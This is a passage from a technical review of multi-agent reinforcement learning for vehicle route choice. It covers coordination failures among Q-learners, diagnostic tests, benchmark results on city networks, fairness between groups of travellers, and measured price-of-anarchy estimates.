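| Row agent: second | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent: third | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a partner that chooses at random, the row agent's three actions are worth −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 on average. Both agents therefore begin with their third action and receive 5. After some exploration, the row agent finds that its second action gives 6. The column agent then finds that its second action gives 7, and they stop there. They would receive 11 only if both switched to their first action together, but an agent that switches alone receives −30.

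In the tests by Matignon and colleagues, plain Q-learning found the 11 in only 16% of trials, even with a carefully tuned exploration schedule.

The agents share every reward here, so their incentives are perfectly aligned. Claus and Boutilier showed that Q-learners in such games will almost surely reach an equilibrium if their learning rates and exploration both fade away in the right manner. That equilibrium may not be the best one, and reaching it may take a very long time because each further step towards it depends on exploration that is becoming rarer.

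### Several good equilibria

Agents can also fail because they aim for different good outcomes. This can happen in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, where two outcomes are worth 10 and agents are penalised if they aim for different ones. An agent may know that its first and third actions can both earn 10, but not which one its partner will choose.

Without the penalty, plain Q-learning succeeded despite this uncertainty in every trial that Matignon and colleagues ran, because small random differences in early experience were enough to lead both agents to the same equilibrium.

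With a penalty of 100, success depended on how quickly the agents stopped exploring. They chose by softmax with a temperature that started at 5,000, and the researchers multiplied it by a fixed factor after each of 3,000 rounds:

| Factor per round | Trials that reached a reward of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 62% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 97% |
| 0.998 | 73% |

With a decay factor of 0.9, the temperature falls below 1 after about 80 rounds, and the agents stop exploring while the first and third actions still look bad because the agents' early play was nearly random. With a factor of 0.998, the temperature is about 12 at the end of the run, so the agents are still exploring heavily. A developer who tried only one schedule could conclude either that Q-learning solves this game or that it never does.

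### Targets that move

An agent's best action changes as the other agents learn. This helps in the climbing game, because each agent's move gives the other a reason to take the next step up, but it does harm when an agent cannot tell what has changed.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan (1993) studied Q-learning hunters that chase prey on a grid. In one task, there were two prey, and two hunters had to reach the same one to catch it. Independent hunters learned to head straight for a prey. This worked only when both chose the same one, and a hunter could not tell whether they had because it could not see its partner. Tan reports that their performance kept fluctuating instead of improving steadily. Hunters that could see their partner learned more slowly at first, because they had many more situations to distinguish, but they soon did much better.

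On the simplified junction, a single vehicle can change which route is faster. The short route takes 62 seconds and is faster when three other vehicles are on the priority road, but with four it takes 66 seconds and is slower. Learners near this point keep changing which route is faster for one another, but they should not stay there for long. Once a few more of them prefer one route, it becomes the better choice for the rest.

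The Q-learners on Psarou and colleagues' network were still divided after 8,000 days. This suggests that their estimates lagged behind the changes, as would happen if old trips still filled much of their memory.

### Noise from other agents' exploration

Even agents that have found the best outcome can lose it. Suppose both agents in the climbing game are playing their first action and receiving 11, and each explores with ε = 0.1. About once in 30 rounds, an agent's partner tries its second action and both receive −30. With α = 0.5, the agent's estimate for its first action drops from 11 to −9.5 after one such round. Its estimate for the third action is about 0, so it switches to that, even though its partner's policy has not changed.

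With α = 0.01, the same accident lowers the estimate only to 10.59. For very small learning steps, a calculation shows that the first action remains the best choice for both agents as long as ε is below about 0.52. Exploration at ordinary rates therefore destroys this equilibrium only when combined with large learning steps.

The noise grows with the number of learners. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one of them explores in a given round is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which Matignon and colleagues call global exploration. At ε = 0.1, this chance is 10% for one agent, 34% for four and 65% for ten. From experience, they recommend α = 0.1 when global exploration is about 0.1. To keep global exploration at about 0.1, ten agents would need an ε of about 0.01, so each would explore about once in 100 rounds.

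In a version of the penalty game for more than two agents, tuned Q-learners succeeded in every trial with up to five agents. When one of the rewards was random, they succeeded in 98% of trials with three agents but 6% with four, even though the larger group had more rounds to learn. With a random reward, an agent that receives a low reward has to work out whether chance, a partner's exploration or a partner's change of policy caused it.

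Large populations can still learn if few agents interact at once. Matignon and colleagues also simulated a surface of 270 small actuators that together push an object to a target, with no more than 16 affecting the object at any moment. After 300 trials, plain Q-learners needed about 20 steps, compared with a best possible of a little over three, and their policies remained unstable. For road traffic, this suggests counting the learners that meet at the same junction at the same time, as well as those in the whole city.

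### Five tests

The following tests each change one part of the experiment. Together they can show whether a population has a bad equilibrium, has settled on the wrong equilibrium, or has not settled at all.

**Researchers can compare the result with the enumerated equilibria.** On Psarou and colleagues' network, ten vehicles with two routes each have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint choices. Their simulator always gives the same travel times for the same routes, so each joint choice needs only one simulated day. The 1,024 days are about an eighth of the time spent on training. The best-reply test then identifies which joint choices are equilibria. The human drivers must keep their routes from the experiment, because other routes could produce different equilibria.

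If even the best equilibrium is much slower than the optimum, incentives are part of the problem. If the agents' routes match an equilibrium slower than the best one, the agents have settled on the wrong equilibrium. If the routes match no equilibrium, the agents have not settled.

Drivers' routes are a better guide than their average travel time to whether they reached the bad equilibrium. When human drivers could also switch routes, the Q-learners' population averaged 65.9 seconds, exactly as at that equilibrium. But the standard deviation between drivers was 21.3 seconds instead of 15.5, so they cannot have been at that equilibrium.

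One test is to save every agent's policy, then retrain one agent from scratch while the others keep their saved policies. That agent's environment no longer changes, so the single-agent guarantee applies if the learner meets its other conditions. The test must be repeated for each agent, because in an equilibrium no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

- If no retrained agent does better than before, the population is probably at an equilibrium. The remaining question is whether a better one exists.
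- If a retrained agent finds a faster route, the population was not at an equilibrium. The agent can learn when the others stand still, so their simultaneous learning is the likely cause.
- If the enumeration shows a faster route but the retrained agent fails to find it, the fault is in the learner itself. Its step size, its observations or a programming error may be to blame.

Psarou and colleagues ran a similar test with a single learning vehicle and found that the algorithms can solve the basic task. But the researchers froze the other drivers at an equilibrium, where one route is clearly better. To explain a bad result, it is better to freeze the other drivers as they were when it occurred. The two routes may then take almost the same time, which makes the choice harder to learn.

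One test is to **switch exploration off** by setting ε to zero, stop all learning, and let each agent take the action it currently prefers. On the simplified junction, ten vehicles that all prefer the short route average 52.5 seconds when they explore with ε = 0.1 and 50 seconds when they don't. Exploration therefore accounts for the whole loss, and the agents have already learned the right choice. If switching exploration off hardly changes the average, the agents' preferences are causing the loss. If the average gets worse, exploration was offsetting part of the loss, as it does on the Braess network.

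One test is to give every agent estimates that are correct at the social optimum, then let them learn and explore as usual. If they stay there, the optimum is stable and the difficulty is reaching it. Different starting estimates or reducing exploration more slowly may then help.

If the agents leave the optimum, the cause depends on whether a single agent gains by leaving while the others stay. If it does, the optimum is not an equilibrium, and incentives are the cause. If it does not, noise from learning has driven the agents away from a good equilibrium, and smaller learning steps or less exploration may keep them there. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in coordination games, an equilibrium that is much better for everyone can break down irreversibly once the noise in partners' behaviour passes a threshold.

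The runs that Psarou and colleagues started at the good equilibrium only partly carry out this test, because the twelve human drivers started at the optimum but the ten vehicles had to learn their routes from scratch. The vehicles' failure shows that Q-learners could not find the good equilibrium, but not whether they would have stayed there.

One test is to **vary the number of learners**, starting with one and adding more while the other agents keep their optimal routes. If a loss appears with only one learner, it can be explained without involving other learners. If it appears suddenly at a certain number, that suggests a coordination problem, as on the simplified junction, where eight learners succeed and nine fail.

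Bad incentives can make results worsen more gradually. On the Braess network, for example, average travel time rises smoothly from 1.5 to 2 as more agents learn to cross. It is best to repeat the test with global exploration held constant, because otherwise each added learner also adds noise.

Three cases with known causes show how the results differ. The exploration rate is ε = 0.01 on the Braess network and ε = 0.1 in the climbing game.

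| Test | Braess network, everyone prefers crossing | Climbing game, settled at 7 with small α | Climbing game, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the equilibria | Matches an equilibrium a third slower than the optimum | Matches the worse of two equilibria | Stays at neither |
| Freeze the others, retrain one | No gain | No gain | A gain if frozen between equilibria |
| Switch exploration off | Average cost rises from 1.99 to 2.00 | Average reward rises from 4.4 to 7 | Depends on when exploration stops |
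| Start from the optimum | Agents leave, since the first to cross saves 0.49 | Agents stay at 11 | One agent leaves after about 15 rounds on average |
| Let only one agent learn, others at the optimum | Total cost rises by 0.01 | The learner finds the 11 | The learner finds the 11 |
| Cause | Incentives | Learning settled on the wrong equilibrium | Learning steps too large for the noise |

A population can have more than one of these problems, and solving one may make another worse. For example, the Q-learners that cycle on the Braess network would fail the retraining test, but correcting their learning errors would move them to the slower equilibrium. Before trying to improve how agents learn, an operator should therefore compare their current travel time with the travel time at the equilibrium they would reach.

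## Testing on city networks and measuring who pays

Researchers can simulate every combination of choices for ten vehicles at one junction, but not for a whole city. In a test on the German city of Ingolstadt, 414 learning vehicles each chose among four routes, which gives 4⁴¹⁴ combinations. Researchers therefore compare the learners with simpler reference points, usually the traffic before the learners arrived. They also have to compare groups of travellers separately, because a small change in the average can hide a gain for some and a loss for others.

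### Building the experiment

Most of these studies use SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator that models the movement of each vehicle, including queues, lane changes and right of way. RouteRL, a framework built by Akman and colleagues, connects SUMO to learning algorithms. Each simulated day, drivers pick a route before they leave and keep to it until they arrive. Learning vehicles accelerate and brake just as human-driven ones do, so any difference in travel time comes from route choice.

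Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *URB*, used RouteRL to build a benchmark with 29 road networks: Ingolstadt and 28 parts of the Île-de-France region around Paris. The smallest has 205 trips and the largest 6,924. An experiment takes five steps:

1. **Demand.** For the French networks, the researchers generated an artificial population from census and travel-survey data, with homes, workplaces and daily trips. They kept the trips inside each area that start in the half hour from 9 a.m.
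2. **Routes.** A program generates four routes for each pair of origin and destination. The researchers drop any trip for which it cannot find four.
3. **Human learning.** For 200 days, every driver is a simulated human who learns from experience.
4. **Training.** A share of the drivers, 40% in the main test, become learning vehicles and train for 6,000 days. The remaining humans stop learning and keep their routes.
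5. **Testing.** The vehicles stop learning too, and the researchers record 100 more days.

The first two steps leave out through traffic and travellers with few alternatives. The three networks tested use real streets, but their average trip lasts only three to four minutes, so they carry much less traffic than in a full rush hour.

The model of human drivers matters even more, because it sets the standard that the vehicles have to beat. In URB, a simulated human driver keeps an estimate of the travel time on each route and always takes the route with the lowest estimate. After each trip, the driver moves that route's estimate 20% of the way towards the time the trip took. This is Q-learning with α = 0.2 and no exploration, so URB's human baseline is itself a population of simple independent learners. The estimates start at the travel times on empty roads, which are usually too low, so drivers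 tend to try other routes when their first one takes longer than estimated.

### How often trained vehicles beat the baseline

Akman and colleagues tested four algorithms. Independent Q-learning and IPPO rewarded each vehicle for its own short trip. MAPPO and QMIX, which share information during training, rewarded it for the fleet's average. The table shows the learning vehicles' average trip in minutes, in the best of three runs:

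| | St. Arnoult, 222 trips | Provins, 523 trips | Ingolstadt, 1,035 trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers, before vehicles arrive | 3.15 | 2.80 | 4.21 |
| Always take the route that is fastest when empty | 3.01 | 2.76 | 4.37 |
| Pick a route at random | 3.58 | 3.04 | 4.81 |
| Independent Q-learning | 3.49 | 3.03 | 4.80 |
| IPPO | 3.34 | 2.92 | 4.72 |
| MAPPO | 3.43 | 3.03 | 4.81 |
| QMIX | 3.12 | 3.14 | 4.55 |

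Trained vehicles beat the human baseline in two of 36 runs, both with QMIX in St. Arnoult. When Akman and colleagues replaced every driver there with a learning vehicle, no algorithm beat the baseline.

The Q-learners did hardly better than random choice in any of the three networks. The problem is their learning rather than their selfish incentives. A selfish vehicle has no reason to choose almost at random when a fixed rule that needs no training gives much shorter trips, and the simulated humans did well with the same incentives and a much simpler method.

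Computing time limited the experiments to three runs. One QMIX run took about 15 hours for St. Arnoult and more than 150 for Ingolstadt. With so few runs, two wins out of three in one small town could be luck.

The benchmark's definition of a win also has a flaw. It compares the learning vehicles' average trip with the earlier average of *all* drivers, although the 40% who switched may already have had longer trips. Suppose the drivers who switched in Ingolstadt averaged 4.5 minutes before and 4.3 afterwards. The benchmark would count this saving as a loss because 4.3 is more than the earlier overall average of 4.21. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, compared vehicles with the drivers they replaced. In Ingolstadt, selfish independent learners gained 3.7%, while the remaining human drivers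 lost 1.7%. The learners in this study also used a different algorithm and trained for longer, so the change of measure may explain only part of the better result.

### Measures for each group

Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, report separate ratios for travellers who switch to an automated fleet and for those who keep driving. Together with the measures in URB, they suggest the following minimum for a city test:

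| Measure | What it tells the operator |
|---|---|
| Travel time of those who switched, before and after | Whether the vehicles' passengers gain |
| Travel time of those who kept driving, before and after | Whether the gain comes at other people's expense |
| Human drivers' time divided by the vehicles' time, after the change | Whether a driver has a reason to switch now |
| Standard deviation of travel times | How unequal trips have become |
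| Average extra time per trip during training | What learning on real roads would cost |
| Average speed and distance driven | Whether vehicles take detours or meet more congestion |

The third measure is easy to misread because it can rise either when the vehicles get faster or when everyone slows down but the human drivers slow down more.

Training can make trips much longer. While the Q-learners trained in Ingolstadt, their trips took 2.6 minutes longer than before on average, and human drivers' trips took 1.1 minutes longer. No city would accept such delays on trips of about four minutes for 6,000 days, so this kind of learning has to happen in a simulator first.

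Averages over all human drivers can still hide losses in particular places, so the operator should also split the results by origin and destination.

### Travellers who learn at different speeds

Michailidis and colleagues asked who benefits from a new link when some travellers adapt faster than others. They simulated 200 Q-learners, with 100 leaving from each of two starting points. All the learners reduced their exploration at the same rate, and each 10,000-round simulation was repeated with 40 random seeds.

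Their first network is a Braess network with two starting points. Each group has its own narrow road to the upper junction, and both groups share the narrow road from the lower junction to the destination. The free link joins the two junctions, and every other road costs 1. (The link costs printed in the 2026 paper do not produce its totals of 300 and 400. These costs, from the group's earlier study, do.)

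When both groups learned at the same rate, the total cost was between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group had a lasting advantage. The researchers then kept the average learning rate at 0.2 but let one group learn up to five times as fast as the other, with rates of about 0.33 and 0.07 at the widest gap. The faster group had shorter trips throughout training and at the end. The price of learning was about the same as before, so an operator who watched only the total cost would have missed the difference between the groups.

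The result does not prove that learning faster helps an individual traveller. The earlier study, by Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, in *Understanding Fairness in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, shows why a group average can mislead. It used the same network but gave the groups different exploration rates, which stayed constant. The group that explored more had shorter trips. The table compares the measured results with a calculation that assumes every agent prefers crossing and leaves that route only by chance:

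| Exploration rate, group 1 / group 2 | Cost relative to the optimum, measured | Calculated | Group 1's average trip minus group 2's, measured | Calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.251 | 1.250 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.2 / 0.6 | 1.183 | 1.182 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| 0.2 / 1.0 | 1.133 | 1.132 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 / 1.0 | 1.039 | 1.037 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Chance accounts for nearly all of the result. Exploring more helps a group because its random choices keep its narrow road clearer, and the other group cannot use that road. Any one member would still do better by not exploring. In the third row, group 2's average trip takes 1.64, but a member who always crossed would need only 1.47.

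Michailidis and colleagues treat exploration as a sign of having resources, since studies find that wealthier people explore more. On this network, however, an agent that explores makes its own trips longer while helping its group. The advantage of fast learners could partly arise the same way, if an agent's fast learning helps its group more than the agent itself. A researcher could test this by giving one member of the slow group the high learning rate and checking whether that agent's own trips become shorter.

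The earlier study also added a link with zero travel time from the first group's starting point to the second's. The equilibrium stayed the same, with a travel time of 2 for everyone. But learners in the second group now had longer trips than those in the first, because the first group could use the second group's narrow road but the second group couldn't use the first's. The gap shrank at exploration rates above 0.5. Two networks with the same price of anarchy can therefore differ greatly in how travel times are distributed among their users.

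### The Amsterdam metro

Michailidis and colleagues then built a simplified Amsterdam metro with five stations. Half the travellers start in the west and half in the east, and all go to Central station. Each link has a scheduled travel time, which doubles if all 200 travellers use the link. The network has three stages: before the North–South line opened in 2018, with that line, and with a hypothetical extra link from West to Amstel.

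The published equilibrium totals equal the optimum at every stage, but recalculating from the link times gives slightly different equilibria:

| Stage | Total at the optimum | Total at equilibrium, recalculated | West's average trip minus East's at equilibrium, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the North–South line | 9,700 | 9,700 | 27.0 minutes |
| With the North–South line | 7,349 | 7,350 | 13.5 minutes |
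| With the West–Amstel link | 6,648 | about 6,704 | 4.1 minutes |

At the last stage, the optimum sends about 29 of the 100 eastern travellers through South station, which takes them 33.5 minutes, while the others need 30. Selfish travellers would not keep to this split, so the price of anarchy is about 1.008, which still rounds to 1.0. According to equilibrium theory, each extension shortens the average trip and narrows the gap between west and east, and selfish routing adds almost no travel time.

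For learners with equal rates, the price of learning eventually settled at 1.0, but they lost time before that. At the first stage, western travellers have only one route, so all the early inefficiency comes from eastern travellers who try the detour through South. If half the eastern travellers take it, the total is 11,000, or 13% above the optimum. With the North–South line, the gap between west and east kept fluctuating around its predicted value, even though the total was close to the optimum.

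Unequal learning rates did more damage at each later stage. At the first two stages, the total still reached the optimum, but took thousands of rounds to do so when the ratio was 5 to 1. When eastern travellers learned faster on the network with the North–South line, western travellers had longer trips than predicted at equilibrium. With the West–Amstel link, the price of learning stayed above 1 until the end of the run at some ratios, and the gap between the groups did not always reach its predicted value.

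Incentives explain a price of anarchy of up to about 1.008 at that stage. Any excess comes from learning, probably because exploration faded before all the agents had correct estimates for the new routes. That extra loss might disappear if they started exploring again, so "lasting" here means lasting to the end of 10,000 rounds.

The model has one destination, equal capacity on every link and only 200 travellers, so it cannot be used to forecast what a new line would do in Amsterdam. But its results show that a planner cannot assume everyone will share the benefit just because the price of anarchy is near 1.

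### What each vehicle tries to minimise

An operator can also change what the vehicles learn to want. Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, compared six objectives in Csömör, a small Hungarian town. After 1,000 days with 1,200 simulated human drivers, they replaced 377 of them with independent deep Q-learners. The vehicles trained for 3,000 days while the humans kept to what they had learned, and then both groups learned for 2,000 more. Positive numbers mean shorter trips:

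| Objective of each vehicle | Vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish: own time | +4.6% | −0.7% | +1.0% |
| Collaborative: own time and the fleet's average | +4.3% | −0.7% | +0.9% |
| Competitive: own time, and delay for humans | +4.6% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| Social: own time and everyone's average | +4.2% | −0.7% | +0.9% |
| Altruistic: everyone's average only | −23.1% | +0.3% | −7.1% |
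| Malicious: delay for humans only | −36.3% | −5.4% | −15.1% |

Selfish vehicles made traffic slightly faster overall but slowed human drivers slightly. Altruistic vehicles, which aimed to shorten everyone's trips, made the average trip 7% longer.

The altruistic fleet failed because its reward was hard to learn from. Each vehicle's reward was the average travel time of all traffic that left within five minutes of it. If that window contains 200 vehicles, a detour that delays one vehicle by a minute changes its reward by only 0.3 seconds, and the variation from other vehicles' exploration easily hides that change. The same dilution explains why the social objective gave almost the same result as the selfish one. Half the reward was the vehicle's own travel time, and the other half barely changed with its route.

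Part of the selfish vehicles' gain may also come from how the researchers modelled human drivers. A simulated driver in Csömör chooses routes at random but favours quicker ones. If the model's unit of time is the minute, a driver with a middling preference for quicker routes picks the slower of two routes 38% of the time when the difference is one minute. A vehicle that reliably picks the quicker route gains even without competing for road space.

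The averages don't show how the effects on human drivers varied within the town. Drivers travelling between some pairs of origin and destination lost time, while others noticed no change or even saved time.

The malicious fleet harmed human drivers more once they started adapting to it, but it always lost far more time than they did. Depending on the network, a malicious fleet can instead save time while harming others. In a RouteRL example with 100 drivers on part of the Cologne network, 40 malicious vehicles slowed human drivers and arrived earlier themselves.

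### One fleet or many selfish vehicles

Jamróz and colleagues studied a fleet under a single controller rather than independent learners. Their city has one bottleneck with two routes and 1,000 drivers. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty but fills up quickly. Route B takes 15 minutes and has more capacity. Each day the controller predicts exactly how many humans will take each route, then divides its own vehicles between the routes to suit its objective.

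A small selfish fleet sends every vehicle along A, which saves the fleet time and delays human drivers. A large selfish fleet keeps some of its vehicles off A, because those on A delay one another and the controller counts that delay. When the fleet's share exceeds about 25%, human drivers are better off than before the fleet arrived, and they gain more than the fleet does.

Independent vehicles would not hold back, since each would count only its own delay. The travel-time formulas and the human model in the study allow a rough calculation of what 400 of them would do:

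| Traffic | Vehicles | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human drivers | – | 15.1 min | 15.1 min |
| 400 individually selfish vehicles, 600 human drivers | 15.6 min | 16.1 min | 15.9 min |
| Equilibrium if everyone minimised travel time | – | – | 16.4 min |
| Social optimum | – | – | 14.8 min |

All 400 vehicles would take A because it would still be about a minute faster than B. They would arrive earlier than the human drivers, which would make switching look attractive, but their trips would take longer than before anyone switched. "Selfish" therefore means opposite things for a large fleet and for many independent vehicles.

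Human drivers come close to the optimum here by accident, because many of them prefer B for reasons other than time, which keeps traffic off A. Selfish vehicles, which choose routes only to minimise their own travel time, remove that benefit. In Csömør's simulated traffic, where the drivers' randomness seems to have increased total travel time, selfish vehicles reduced it. Whether they help a city therefore depends partly on the human route choices they replace.

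The optimum also gives drivers unequal travel times, since about 600 take A and need 12 minutes, while the other 400 take B and need 19. Jamróz and colleagues found the same trade-off in their simulations, where a large social fleet reached the optimum but widened the spread of travel times. A small social fleet sent all its vehicles along B, so the improvement depended on its own passengers taking the slower route.

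Malicious fleets slowed human drivers down. Large ones also made traffic swing between the routes and lost time themselves. But when drivers could switch freely between their own cars and the fleet, the largest market shares went to malicious fleets and those that gave up some of their own time to harm others. A commercial operator could therefore profit from making ordinary driving worse, even if its passengers' trips become no faster. A selfish fleet gained most, at the human drivers' expense, when traffic was light to moderate. In very heavy traffic, joining made little difference.

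### Traffic signals

Independent learning should do less harm at traffic lights than in route choice, because a signal controller's own reward includes most of the delay it causes. Suppose that ten cars wait on one approach to a junction and four on another. Keeping the light green for the ten cars for another 10 seconds delays the other four by 40 seconds in total. All 40 seconds count in the reward of a controller that minimises delay at its junction, whereas the sixty-first driver on Pigou's narrow road counts none of the delay they cause the others.

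A controller rewarded only for reducing delay at its own junction ignores its effect on neighbouring junctions. It may release cars into a street that is already full, or break up a group of cars that would otherwise have met a series of green lights. Without such effects, minimising the delay at every junction separately would minimise it for the city, since the total is the sum of the delays at each junction. Independent control should therefore add the most delay where junctions are close together and queues reach back from one to the next.

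Results from the 2021 benchmark RESCO, by James Ault and Guni Sharon, fit this reasoning. A separate deep Q-learner at each junction did better than earlier leading methods in many of its tests. A benchmark like this cannot show how far the independent controllers were from the best possible coordination, so an operator with short blocks and heavy traffic should still try rewarding each controller for reducing its neighbours' delay as well as its own.

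## Checking the size of the loss on real roads and with human drivers

On a real road network, nobody knows every trip, the delay curve of every road or the best possible routing, so researchers have to model at least part of any comparison. Their estimates of the time lost to selfish routing range from 0.5% to about 50%, partly because they compare different things.

### Modelled and measured losses

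Some researchers compute both the equilibrium and the optimum from a map. Youn, Jeong and Gastner (2007), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, modelled the main roads of Boston, London and New York. In Boston, they simulated one stream of vehicles from Harvard Square to Boston Common, with no other traffic on the 246 road segments, and assumed that delay rises with the tenth power of traffic. They varied the size of the stream and found the largest loss at 10,000 vehicles an hour, where total travel time at equilibrium was 1.30 times the optimum. The theoretical maximum ratio for delay curves this steep is about 3.5.

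Later papers have treated this result as a claim about the average driver. *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences* (Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2020) cites it for the statement that drivers waste 30% extra time on average. But 1.30 is the maximum over all traffic levels for a single trip, and Youn and colleagues computed it without observing any drivers. They also loosely describe the wasted time as 30% of drivers' travel time, but if a trip takes 1.30 times as long as it should, the wasted share is 0.30/1.30, or 23%.

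The computed loss was far smaller on another network. In *When is selfish routing bad?*, Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) used a map of the main roads of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research, with 528 origin-destination pairs. At the median demand of about 360,000 trips an hour, the equilibrium was 0.5% slower than the optimum.

Other researchers start from measurements. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2016), in a paper also called *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, used average speeds for every minute of 2012 on 13,000 road segments in eastern Massachusetts. They converted the speeds into traffic volumes, estimated how many vehicles travelled between each pair of places, and fitted a delay curve on the assumption that drivers were at equilibrium. For the evening rush hours of April, they then divided total travel time at the observed volumes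 by total travel time at a computed optimum. This ratio averaged about 1.5 on each of three overlapping highway networks.

The numerator of this ratio comes from observed behaviour, so the ratio is closer to a price of learning than to a price of anarchy. Errors in estimated demand also distort the ratio, because they affect only the denominator. Suppose all traffic uses a single road, so that routing cannot cause any loss. The road carries 1.5 times its rated capacity, and its travel time follows a common curve, 1 + 0.15z⁴, where z is traffic divided by capacity. If the researchers underestimate demand by 10%, they will find a ratio of 1.30 instead of 1.

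Two details suggest that errors like this matter in the Massachusetts results. On some days the ratio was above 2.2, which exceeds the limit of 2.15 for fourth-power delay curves, although the fitted curves may be steeper and so have a higher limit. The daily ratios for one network also showed no obvious correlation with those for the larger network that contains it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra routes in the larger network, but noise would produce the same pattern. Dividing a modelled equilibrium by a modelled optimum, with the same demand in both, would remove much of the doubt.

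*Routing Games in the Wild* (Monnot, Benita and Piliouras, 2017) puts an upper limit on the loss without computing an optimum. Its data cover 15,875 students in Singapore, who carried sensors that logged their location every 13 seconds for up to four days. The researchers divided the students' morning travel times by the times that Google's route planner gave for light traffic. This ratio is an upper limit because no routing can make trips faster than they would be on empty roads.

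That limit is 1.34 overall, but 1.18 for public transport and 1.86 for cars. The data therefore rule out a ratio of 2.15 for car trips, but not a ratio of 1.5.

An earlier version of the study, *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017), gave a range of 1.11 to 1.22. The lower figure was calculated by dividing by Google's travel times for heavy traffic. Those times are for the fastest route through existing traffic, which is a benchmark for one driver, like the 1.01 that a single agent can achieve on the Braess network. This means 1.11 is not a reliable lower limit on the loss to everyone.

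| Place | Travel time compared | With | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, London, New York (Youn and colleagues) | Modelled equilibrium, one trip, worst traffic level | Modelled optimum | 1.30, 1.24, 1.28 |
| Sioux Falls (Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues) | Modelled equilibrium, 528 trip pairs, median demand | Modelled optimum | 1.005 |
| Eastern Massachusetts (Zhang and colleagues) | Volumes inferred from measured speeds, evening rush hour | Modelled optimum | About 1.5 on average |
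| Singapore (Monnot and colleagues) | Recorded trips to school | Light-traffic times | At most 1.34 (cars 1.86, public transport 1.18) |

None of these ratios is a general figure for how much time drivers waste.

### Why the loss depends on demand

Youn and colleagues illustrate the price of anarchy with a version of Pigou's two roads. A bridge takes as many minutes as there are drivers on it, and a freeway always takes 10 minutes. Keeping the roads fixed and changing only the number of drivers gives the following results:

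| Drivers | On the bridge at equilibrium | On the bridge at the optimum | Total time at equilibrium | Total time at the optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7 | 5 | 49 | 45 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 100 | 75 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 200 | 175 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 975 | 1.03 |

With five drivers, the bridge is the best choice for each of them and for the group. The ratio peaks at ten, when the bridge has become as slow as the freeway. Beyond that, extra drivers take the freeway whether drivers minimise their own travel time or the group's. The loss stays at 25 minutes while total travel time grows, so the ratio falls.

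When every road slows down with use, the ratio falls in heavy traffic for a different reason. The fixed part of each travel time becomes small compared with the part that grows with traffic. If the growing part rises with the same power of traffic on every road, selfish drivers and a central planner divide traffic in almost the same proportions. In very light traffic, everyone can take the shortest route without delaying anyone. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy tends to 1 at both extremes on any network whose delay curves are polynomials. They also constructed a three-road network where it does not tend to 1, because the growth rate of the delay curves keeps oscillating. The theorem does not cover a data link with a fixed capacity, because traffic on it cannot grow without limit.

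Between light and heavy traffic, the ratio can have several peaks. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) describes the same pattern in Boston, London and New York, where the ratio starts at 1 in light traffic, rises and falls at intermediate levels, and returns to 1 as traffic increases further. In the bridge example, the peak comes just before selfish drivers start to use the freeway. A city has many routes that come into use at different traffic levels, which probably explains the extra peaks. An operator should therefore compute the ratio at several levels of demand, including the usual rush hour.

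The ratio can be near 1 even in a severe jam, because every route may be so slow that perfect coordination would save little. Kreindler, in *Peakhour Road Congestion Pricing*, makes the related point that the level of congestion does not directly measure how inefficient an equilibrium is. In Kreindler's data from Bangalore, delay rose moderately and linearly with traffic density, whereas Youn and colleagues assumed that it rises with the tenth power of hourly volume. Density and hourly volume are different measures, but a model with a very steep delay curve may greatly overstate the loss in a city like Bangalore.

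### Whether people reach equilibrium

Among the Singapore students who used the same means of transport every day, about 94% also took the same route. But their usual choices were not necessarily the best ones. Monnot and colleagues compared each student with the fastest student who travelled from the same neighbourhood to the same school at about the same time, using the same kind of transport. Half of the slower students took over 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest, on trips that averaged about 29 minutes across all students.

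This comparison probably overstates the students' mistakes. Two students who take the same road can arrive minutes apart because of a red light, and the method counts the difference as regret. Some may also have chosen a slower route because it was cheaper or their friends used it. But in about half of the groups the researchers could follow for at least two days, the same student was always the fastest, so chance does not explain all of the differences.

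Laboratory experiments remove most of these complications. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) ran 12 sessions in which 18 people chose between two roads 200 times, for money. Travel time was 6 + 2m units on the main road with m drivers and 12 + 3s units on the side road with s drivers. At equilibrium, 12 people use the main road, six use the side road, and every trip takes 30 units. Moving one person to the side road gives the optimum, which lowers the total from 540 to 539. The price of anarchy is only 1.002, so almost all of any substantial loss must come from how people learn.

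On average, 5.98 people used the side road when players saw only their own travel time, and 6.06 when they saw the times on both roads. These averages are almost exactly at equilibrium, but the number of people on the side road never settled, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. The travel-time formulas then give average trips of 30.9 and 30.8, about 3% above the optimum. These players lost time even though they used each road about as often as equilibrium theory predicts, as did the oscillating learners that Chotibut and colleagues studied.

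Players who changed roads more often tended to earn less. About 44% of players usually switched after a bad trip, while 14% tended to switch after a good one, perhaps because they expected others to crowd onto the same road. The rest fitted neither pattern clearly.

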